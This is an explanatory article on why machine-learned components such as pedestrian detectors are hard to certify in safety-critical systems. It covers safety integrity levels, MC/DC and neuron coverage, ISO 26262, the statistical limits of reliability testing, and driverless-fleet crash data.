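# Black-box machine learning in safety-critical systems: why it is hard to trust, and how integrity and coverage fail

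## How safety-critical software earns trust, and what changes with a learned component

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, car brakes, infusion pumps and the shutdown systems of chemical plants. Software now runs most of these systems, and for decades programmers wrote it as explicit rules. In some newer systems, part of the work is done by a learned component, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data by machine learning. Learned components detect pedestrians in camera images, flag hospital patients who may be getting worse, and advise pilots. Engineers often call such a component a black box because they can observe its outputs, but its internals don't show the reasons for those outputs in a form they could check.

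Unease about opaque technology in safety systems is older than machine learning. Until the 1980s, simple electromechanical relays carried out the logic of industrial shutdown systems. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text (Lundteigen, 2026), recounts that many safety professionals resisted programmable controllers when they arrived. They found relays easy to understand and verify, and feared that a software fault could lie hidden for years until a particular operating condition triggered it. In 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508, which set out how to use such technology safely. Railways, carmakers and process plants have since built their own standards on it or alongside it. The current edition dates from 2010, and voting on a third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

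### From hazard to requirement to test

Work on a safety-critical system starts with hazard analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and analysts ask what could go wrong with it, how often, and with what consequences. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the rotating drum and the water are hazards, the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs, and the outcome ranges from a wet floor to crushed fingers. Where the risk is too high, engineers add a safety function, such as a lock that holds the door shut until the drum stops.

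They then write down what the function must do. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an eight-step process in which this safety requirements specification comes after the analysis of hazards and risks and before design, testing, monitoring and certification. Each requirement has to be specific enough for a test to show whether the system meets it.

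Requirements tracing connects the documents. Lundteigen uses the example requirement that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure. The architecture document assigns the pressure reading to a safety input module and the shutdown logic to a named controller. The detailed design names the pressure transmitter, the input channel and the valve that must close. Programmers write code for that design, and testers write tests for the original requirement. An assessor can start from any requirement and find the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. The assessor can also trace any piece of code back to the requirement it serves. If there is none, somebody has to explain why the code is there.

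How strict all this must be depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508 has four levels. For functions that operate continuously or are needed in a hazardous situation at least once a year, the standard sets the following ranges for the rate of dangerous failures. The last column converts the upper end of each range into the shortest average interval between dangerous failures that the level allows.

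| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Shortest average interval |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1e-6 to 1e-5 | 100,000 hours (about 11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1e-7 to 1e-6 | 1 million hours (about 114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1e-8 to 1e-7 | 10 million hours (about 1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1e-9 to 1e-8 | 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) |

Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

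Nobody can run a program for 11,400 years to see whether it fails. Failure statistics also don't carry over from hardware to software. Engineers can estimate how fast a valve wears out from other valves of the same type, but a programming error is in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. A safety integrity level therefore also sets how much care the developers must take. For example, IEC 61508 highly recommends automated checks for error-prone language features at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but not at the lower levels. Trust in the finished program depends largely on evidence about how people specified, wrote and checked it.

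### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Tests written from the requirements may not exercise all of a program. Structural coverage measures how much of the program's code and decision logic they have exercised. Its weakest common form, statement coverage, requires only that every statement run at least once. The strictest common form is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the American aviation guidance DO-178B requires for level A software, the most critical class (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*).

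A condition is a single statement that is either true or false, and a decision is the whole expression that combines conditions. MC/DC requires tests to make every condition and every decision take both values, and to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, gives a requirement to practise on: if the mode is STANDBY and the status is ENABLED or ACTIVE, the software shall store the current time. Write A for "the mode is STANDBY", B for "the status is ENABLED" and C for "the status is ACTIVE". The decision is then "A and (B or C)". Three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

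| Test | A | B | C | Store the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. If a programmer had forgotten the ACTIVE status and written "A and B", test 4 would expose the mistake. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, would also give every condition and the decision both values, but a program that checked only A would pass both.

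In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report a survey of the logic in five airborne units in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

Full MC/DC does not prove that the logic is correct. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", all four tests in the table still give the expected answers, and they also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code. The error appears only when the mode is not STANDBY and the status is ACTIVE, a combination the table leaves out. Replacing test 2 with that combination keeps full MC/DC and catches the error.

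The measure is mainly useful for finding code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. If a developer leaves in a branch written for a test bench, tests based on the requirements will probably never execute it, and the coverage analysis will show the gap. The team then has to decide whether to add a test, add a requirement, or remove the code. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against closing such gaps with tests written from the code, because those tests cannot reveal a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement. Every step of the method depends on a written statement of what the program should do.

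### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Most learned components that process images or other sensor data are neural networks. A network is a long calculation built from small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results become the inputs to the next layer. In a pedestrian detector, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the final outputs are boxes on the image, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a detector commonly has millions of them.

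Training sets the parameters. People first draw a box around every pedestrian in a large collection of images. A program then runs some of the images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the network's boxes and the human ones. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, then moves them all a small step. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. After many thousands of steps, the network's boxes mostly match the human ones. Developers usually freeze the parameters before release, so the finished component performs a fixed calculation.

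Developers divide their labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the network. A network can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers compare versions of the network on a separate validation set and use it to decide when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to estimate how often the chosen network errs on inputs that resemble the test set. Often all three parts come from a random split of one collection, so the test set also lacks any kind of input missing from that collection.

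### Data in place of a specification

Software engineers write a requirement and then write code to meet it. The developers of a pedestrian detector have no comparable rule, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Lundteigen observes that the specification of such a system is only implicit in its training data. The National Academies also treat the data as the specification, and add that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the smoothness assumption that an input between two known cases should get an answer between theirs. The National Academies caution that some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting this assumption.

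The data a system needs depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the term standards use for the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of an automated driving system for use only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. From this description, developers know that they need no night-time images, and the operator knows when to keep the system switched off. But the description does not list everything the car may meet in those conditions, such as new kinds of vehicle.

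Two reasons people call a component a black box are secrecy and complexity, and they need different remedies. If the supplier keeps the design secret, a contract or regulator can fix this by giving an assessor access to it. If the component is too complex, an engineer with every parameter printed out still could not follow how millions of multiplications produce a bounding box around a person. Large hand-written programs can also be this hard to follow, and simpler designs or better analysis tools may help.

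The remaining reason is that there is no written rule to compare the component with. Even an engineer who managed to follow every step of the calculation would have no document stating what the network should compute for this particular arrangement of pixels, and could judge the calculation only by looking at the picture. Learned components are usually both complex and missing such a rule, and disclosure by the supplier solves neither problem.

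### Integrity failures and coverage failures

Engineers use the word integrity in three established ways. One is safety integrity, the idea behind the SIL table, which concerns whether a safety function works when needed. The IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, describes it as the ability of a system to achieve its safety functions under all the stated conditions (*safety integrity*, 2017). IEC 61508 defines it as a probability, in the text Johnson reproduces in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*. Under either definition, a claim of safety integrity applies only under the stated conditions.

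Data integrity means that data stay complete and unaltered between their source and their use. Checksums and digital signatures help protect integrity, but they do not make the data true, because an intact file can still hold a false measurement.

In satellite navigation, integrity is how far a user can trust the position the system supplies, and it includes a timely alert when the position is no longer good enough to use. An aircraft on a landing approach can cope with a lost signal by climbing away, but an altitude that looks normal and is wrong by fifty metres is much more dangerous. Aviation therefore sets a maximum tolerable error for each kind of operation, and a maximum time for warning the pilot if the error may exceed it.

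This navigational sense fits learned components best. An integrity failure is a wrong output that the system treats as valid, with no timely warning. A coverage failure is one caused by training or test data with too few examples, or none, of conditions the system meets. Coverage here describes how well the data match the world, unlike structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Engineers judge data coverage by completeness (whether the data set contains every relevant combination of conditions) and representativeness (whether it contains them in the expected proportions).

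A hypothetical example shows how one failure leads to the other. A company builds a pedestrian detector for cars that drive in cities at up to 50 km/h, and its operating domain includes heavy rain. Its crews recorded mostly in dry weather because water on the lens spoiled the pictures, so only 40 of the 200,000 pedestrians in the training set are under an open umbrella. The test set comes from the same recordings and has 20,000 pedestrians, 4 of them under umbrellas. The detector finds 19,800 of the 20,000, or 99%. Even if it missed all four people with umbrellas, that would be only 4 of its 200 misses, and nobody would notice a pattern from the overall score.

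On a wet morning, perhaps one pedestrian in three carries an umbrella. A woman steps off the kerb with hers tilted against the wind, hiding her head and shoulders. The car's detector gives the shape a score of 0.08, and the software discards every detection that scores below 0.5. The program that plans the car's path therefore receives an empty list, as it would if the road were empty. The camera works, the processor finishes on time and every checksum matches, so no alarm sounds and the car continues at 14 metres a second.

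The detector missed the woman because of a gap in the training data, which is a coverage failure. The planning program then used the empty list as if it were correct, which is an integrity failure. If a separate check had found the image unlike the training data and slowed the car, the detector would still have missed her, but the system would not have relied on its output. The National Academies recommend that kind of hedging when a vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object. An integrity failure can also occur without a gap in the data, for example when a memory fault changes a parameter and the car keeps using the altered network.

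## Why the usual safety argument breaks when the function is learned

The conventional argument for safety-critical software traces hazards to requirements, requirements to code, and code to reviews and tests. Carmakers follow it under ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) goes through the software part of that standard clause by clause to assess which requirements a learned component could meet. It sums up the standard's logic as the principle that if developers work with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failures falls to an acceptable level. ISO 26262 was written for software that people program. It grades rigour in four levels, A to D, and lists 83 methods for achieving it, including coding rules, inspections and coverage measurements.

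### Examples in place of a requirement

An ordinary-looking requirement such as "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is hard to specify fully, because somebody has to state what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image. Salay and Czarnecki tried to write such conditions. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description leaves out a person in a wheelchair. An object more than eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects aren't pedestrians either. Conditions like these settle only some cases, and a program that looks for legs and a torso also needs a definition of those in pixels.

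The examples that developers supply instead of a requirement specify the correct answer for far fewer inputs. A requirement to trip a reactor on high pressure specifies what to do at every possible pressure reading, including ones never recorded. A training set of 200,000 labelled pedestrian images specifies the answer only for those images. For any other image, the network's answer also depends on its design and the details of training.

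The same training data, treated as a specification, can produce different functions. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained three networks of slightly different design to steer a car, using the same driving images. The three scored almost identically on the ordinary test set. The researchers then changed only the brightness of 2,000 test images, and for each network they found more than 1,700 altered images on which the networks disagreed. One network steered correctly to the left on one image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

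A good fit to the training data does not count as verification either, because training produces that fit, so it is not an independent check.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different requirement. Engineers can specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" using radar or laser sensors, and the requirement covers every pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring developers to use conventional programming wherever it is adequate. It is not adequate when a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person. Even then, developers can write a partial specification, for example that the answer must stay the same when the person appears further to the right or when snow is falling.

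### Tracing, review and repair

A network of three units is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that earlier processing has reduced each patch of an image to two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how leg-like the lower half is and one for how head-like the upper half is. The network then calculates:

- unit 1 = max(0, legs − 0.2)
- unit 2 = max(0, head − 0.2)
- unit 3 = max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 0.7)

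The program reports a pedestrian if unit 3 is above zero. Here is what it does with three patches, the last of which shows the woman under the umbrella.

| Patch | Legs | Head | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp post | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no pedestrian (right) |
| Pedestrian in dry weather | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | pedestrian (right) |
| Pedestrian under umbrella | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | no pedestrian (wrong) |

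Suppose training produced the constants 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. An assessor who asks which requirement the 0.7 serves will get no useful answer. Training arrived at the 0.7 because the loss was low there, and the 0.7 affects the verdict on every patch, so a trace would have to link it to everything the detector is for. Real networks are harder to trace than this toy example, whose units have meanings. Pei and colleagues point out that one cannot always match a unit in a real network to a particular object or property.

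A code reviewer has little to find here. The program multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. The reviewer may catch real faults, such as a wrong index or an overflow, but no single line makes the program miss the woman. With other parameters, the same lines could sort X-ray images.

The network is also harder to repair. Suppose the developers lower 0.7 to 0.45. The network now detects the woman, because unit 3 comes out at 0.15, but it also classifies the lamp post as a pedestrian, at 0.05. A value of 0.55 would get both right, but the developers can choose it only because they have seen both patches.

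In practice, the developers add pictures of umbrellas and retrain the network rather than edit its constants by hand, and each training step can move every parameter. Pei and colleagues describe developers as influencing the learned rules indirectly, by changing the data, the features or the architecture. They tried such a repair on three networks that read handwritten digits, adding 100 images that had caused errors to the original 60,000. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images (images altered on purpose to cause mistakes). That is encouraging, but an average does not show whether the networks now misread some digits they used to read correctly. Engineers can often work out which functions a change to a conventional program affects and retest those, but they have no such list after retraining, so the safe course is to repeat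 all the tests.

### Why a network passes MC/DC almost at once

All three units use the same decision in the code: if the sum is below zero, output zero. This decision has a single condition, so MC/DC requires one case in which it is true and one in which it is false. The lamp post provides both, because the sum is positive in unit 1 and negative in unit 2. The last decision, whether unit 3 is above zero, needs one patch for each outcome, which the lamp post and the dry-weather pedestrian provide. These two tests achieve full MC/DC, but the program runs the same lines on the woman with the umbrella and misclassifies her.

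A larger network has more parameters but hardly any more decisions in its code. Pei and colleagues measured line coverage, a weaker criterion than MC/DC, on 15 networks for tasks from reading digits to detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code for every network, and a single input was enough for most of them.

If a programmer had written a rule for umbrellas, tests using images from dry days would never execute it, and the coverage report would show the gap. A network's handling of umbrellas is instead spread over numbers that the program uses for every image, so engineers can reach full structural coverage and still learn almost nothing about how the network handles rare inputs.

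### How much of ISO 26262 remains

Salay and Czarnecki's verdicts on the main groups of requirements were as follows.

| Requirement in ISO 26262 | Does it apply to a learned component? |
|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | Generally no, though some could make a model easier to interpret |
| Specification of safety requirements | Partly: a partial specification, plus requirements on the data |
| Fault-tolerant architecture | Yes |
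| Design principles for software units | No, because they assume conventional programming |
| Unit testing | Generally yes, with some methods adapted |
| Structural coverage, including MC/DC | Not directly, though similar measures might serve the purpose |
| Verification by inspection, analysis and proof | Generally yes, but it relies heavily on being able to interpret the model |

They also estimated how many of the standard's checking methods would still apply, counting highly recommended methods double. If engineers can interpret the model but have no specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods still apply. If they have a specification but cannot interpret the model, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods do. Testing is barely affected in that case because a tester only needs to know the right answer.

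A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for the combination, but it can be no better than the lower figure in each pair, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. The percentages rest on their own judgement of each method, and they count methods, so they are a poor guide to how many faults each method would have caught. Still, they give a fairly good picture of what is lost. Most of the standard's provisions for showing that a component is correct no longer apply, though those for tolerating a faulty component still do.

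Salay and Czarnecki proposed new requirements to fill the gaps. Developers would have to specify their data sets, use the safety case to justify any model that is harder to interpret than the task requires, and check that a component passed each test for the right reason.

### Neuron coverage

If the code has too few branches to measure, perhaps the units of the network can take their place. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage on this idea. A neuron is another word for a unit, and it counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a set of tests T and a network with the neurons N, neuron coverage is

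NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes how other researchers have adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), with criteria for how neurons in one layer affect those in the next.

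In the three-unit network, with t = 0, the lamp post activates one neuron. The dry-weather pedestrian activates all three, which brings coverage to 100%. The woman under the umbrella cannot raise coverage further, so the measure gives testers no reason to look for her. A stricter measure that counted every pattern of active and inactive neurons would not help either, because she produces the same pattern as the lamp post.

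Neuron coverage is at least harder to achieve than line coverage. The ten random inputs that executed all the code activated no more than 34% of the neurons in any of the 15 networks, at a threshold of 0.75. Pei and colleagues built a tool, DeepXplore, that alters an input step by step to activate idle neurons and to make similar networks disagree. If one network classifies an image as a car and the others classify it as a face, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody has labeled the image. The tool found thousands of such inputs. But on three networks for detecting malicious PDF files, the ordinary test set already reached 100% neuron coverage, and DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 inputs per network that caused disagreement.

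Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage find more defects. They used eight networks, six for classifying images and two for steering a car. Starting from sets of 100 images, they ran two standard algorithms that make small changes to an image to cause an error. To each algorithm they added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons, and they varied the term's weight to produce 2,095 test suites with different levels of coverage. A suite's defect detection rate was the share of its altered images that the network got wrong.

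Across eight networks, two algorithms and four thresholds, there were 64 possible correlations between coverage and defect detection. Only 2 were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 cases. As the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%.

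Part of that fall is unsurprising, since the algorithm had to pursue two goals at once. The "defects" were also deliberate attacks, not gaps in the data such as missing umbrellas. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the goal when generating tests, but they don't call it useless. A developer can also largely determine the coverage result by choosing the threshold. In their figures, the unaltered images activated 86% of neurons on average at a threshold of 0, and 1.2% at 0.75.

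Other experiments support this conclusion. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues, from a preliminary study, that earlier successes in finding faults probably came from the search for adversarial inputs rather than from coverage. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues studied networks retrained on tests from a coverage-driven tool. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose but model quality did not rise with it. The tool was also less effective than a standard attack algorithm that ignores coverage.

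Researchers have since devised finer measures. One of the most prominent, Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary over the test suite, and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) uses a small calculation to show that, strangely for a coverage measure, adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with the outputs +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

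The original NLC proposal updates the value only when it rises, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the final value is 62.5 if the ±5 tests run first and 100 if the ±10 tests run first. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still help a tool generate varied tests, but that is much less than showing that testing is complete.

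Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers in this field and listed the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. So high neuron coverage may be a by-product of useful testing, but it is weak evidence in a safety case. Measuring the inputs themselves may be more promising. Kim and colleagues mention one such method, input domain coverage, which measures how many combinations of features the test inputs contain and correlates strongly with finding faults.

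### Are large conventional programs any better understood?

Nobody fully understands a program of several million lines either, and engineers release such programs with some bugs still in them. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found no clear correlation between code coverage and finding defects, so coverage is a doubtful guide even for ordinary software. One could conclude that safety engineers hold learned components to a standard that their own software doesn't meet.

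The objection is largely right about comprehension, and the comparison sometimes even favours the learned component. Engineers can read a small decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and can apply branch coverage and MC/DC to it directly, even though its rules came from data.

The objection is weaker on specification. A reactor program that fails to trip the reactor at high pressure is wrong even if nobody thought to test that pressure, and an engineer can look for the mistake by reading the code against the requirement. Engineers can't check a pedestrian detector this way, so somebody has to come across an image it gets wrong before the mistake is known.

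Salay and Czarnecki also point out that developers of conventional software can fix every error on known inputs, and that ISO 26262 therefore treats each failed test as serious. A learned component normally still makes some errors on its test set. Its developers could train on those cases too, but they would then need a new test set to find out whether the component had improved.

### What the National Academies conclude

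The National Academies concluded in a 2025 report that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. They attribute the components' significant error rates to incomplete sensor data, for instance when one object hides another, and to statistical learning methods, which tend to allow mistakes in rare cases in exchange for better results in common ones.

The imaginary detector described earlier misses 1% of pedestrians. If the car passes ten an hour, the detector misses one every ten hours on average. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Most misses would not be dangerous, since the camera takes many pictures of each person and the car may carry other sensors. But to reach even SIL 1, the rest of the system would have to make all but about one in 10,000 misses harmless.

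The proposed remedy starts with written requirements for how many examples the component needs and along which dimensions they must vary. For each scenario in the operating domain, the developers would collect a first batch of data, train on growing portions of it, and plot accuracy against the number of examples to estimate how much data a given accuracy target will take. Scenarios in which a mistake does more harm get stricter targets, so that good results on dry days can't make up for bad ones in the rain. A separate team should write its own data requirements for verification, because a team that omitted umbrellas from the training data will probably omit them from the tests too.

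The tools for this are immature, and the National Academies call for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. Some assumptions behind the data also cannot be checked before deployment, such as whether the examples vary in all the ways that matter. Mathematical proof does not yet scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

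## What testing from the outside can show

Engineers who can't judge a component by reading it can still run it many times and count the failures. Suppose that it fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, high values of p become hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p for which a clean run had only a 5% chance:

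(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the component fails less than once in 1,000 trials. A component that failed more often would pass the same test less than 5% of the time.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. A frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The requirement formally excludes software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable.

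The table applies the rule to this target and to the four safety integrity levels.

| At most one dangerous failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 million hours (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10 million hours (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
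| 100 million hours (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 1 billion hours (airliners) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These are minimum figures. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and after two failures it becomes 6.3.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest levels

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

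Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a system has run for a period t₀ without failure. They calculated the chance that it survives a further period t as t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t = t₀, so after 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give the system only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure.

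Neither paper claims that highly reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But that record came from years of use, and a safety authority has to decide before use begins. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 systems, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing is not enough for avionics but questions whether the software needs to be that reliable. It may not need to be if another part of the system can keep a software failure from causing an accident.

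### What driverless fleets have shown

Cars need less evidence than airliners because human drivers set a lower standard. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to Safety*, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat the American averages for 2013. The distances in the second row of the table allow for failures during the test and give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 20%.

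| Distance needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

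Fleets have since become much larger. On 24 September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, published results for more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June. It reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Its figures three months earlier covered 220 million miles, so the fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, roughly nine times the pace of Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet.

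The method is to count Waymo's crashes, whoever was at fault, and compare the rate per mile with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo documents changes to the method and publishes the mileage for each location and a list of crashes with the identifiers of its reports to the federal road safety agency, so outsiders can check much of the arithmetic.

The evidence is strong for injury crashes. Waymo puts the reduction at 841 crashes, which implies about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a margin of error of about 14% for a rate based on 185 crashes. The human benchmark is less certain. Waymo's numbers imply about 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers and 68 for its own cars, whereas the national figure for human drivers was 77 reported injuries over the same distance. A local benchmark is fairer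 because the national figure counts injured people rather than crashes and includes freeways, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which benchmark is used. Even so, Waymo's benchmark would have to be about five times too high for there to be no reduction.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, analysed about 50 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga (2026), it found that their rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Lead researcher Eric Teoh cautioned that the Austin sample was smaller.

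The effect on deaths is much less certain. At the national rate for human drivers, 270 million miles would involve only about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock require. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. Waymo's 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, which are more common, so it cannot show the death rate on its own. At the current pace, the fleet will pass 435 million miles within a year, but confirming a 20% improvement in the death rate would still take more than 50 years.

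Independent critics have pointed to other limits. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) adds that human crash rates vary with many factors and that companies have an incentive to pick favourable data.

The results also describe whole vehicles with several kinds of sensors, so they don't give the error rate of any one learned component. The miles came from cars already in service without a driver, so nobody had this evidence when deciding whether the first driverless cars were safe enough.

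### Independence, matching conditions and a fixed model

Three assumptions lie behind the 3/n rule, and learned components strain all of them.

A test provides weaker evidence when its frames are not independent. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all 3,000 frames of a test video. If the frames were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 0.1%. But if the video shows 100 people for 30 frames each, and the detector tends to either find a person in all 30 frames or miss them in all 30, the test has only about 100 trials, and the limit rises to 3%.

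Independence matters again when engineers combine several programs and let them vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independent versions would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Longer tests may not reveal these shared failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, they occur once in ten million hours, so a hundred years of testing would most likely show none.

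The second assumption is that the test conditions match those in use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error rate as

G = Σ Op(x) × [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0]

The sum runs over all possible inputs, and Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability that input x occurs. For a given profile, G is the probability of failure on demand that IEC 61508 uses. Because G depends on the profile, the same network has different failure rates in different places.

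A detector might miss 0.1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 5% in heavy rain. If 2% of the pedestrians it meets are in heavy rain, it misses about 0.2% overall. In a city where that share is 30%, the same detector with the same parameters misses about 1.6%, roughly eight times as many. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Developers can measure how well test data match the operating domain, but if they have never tested in rain, they can't find the miss rate there by driving more miles in dry weather.

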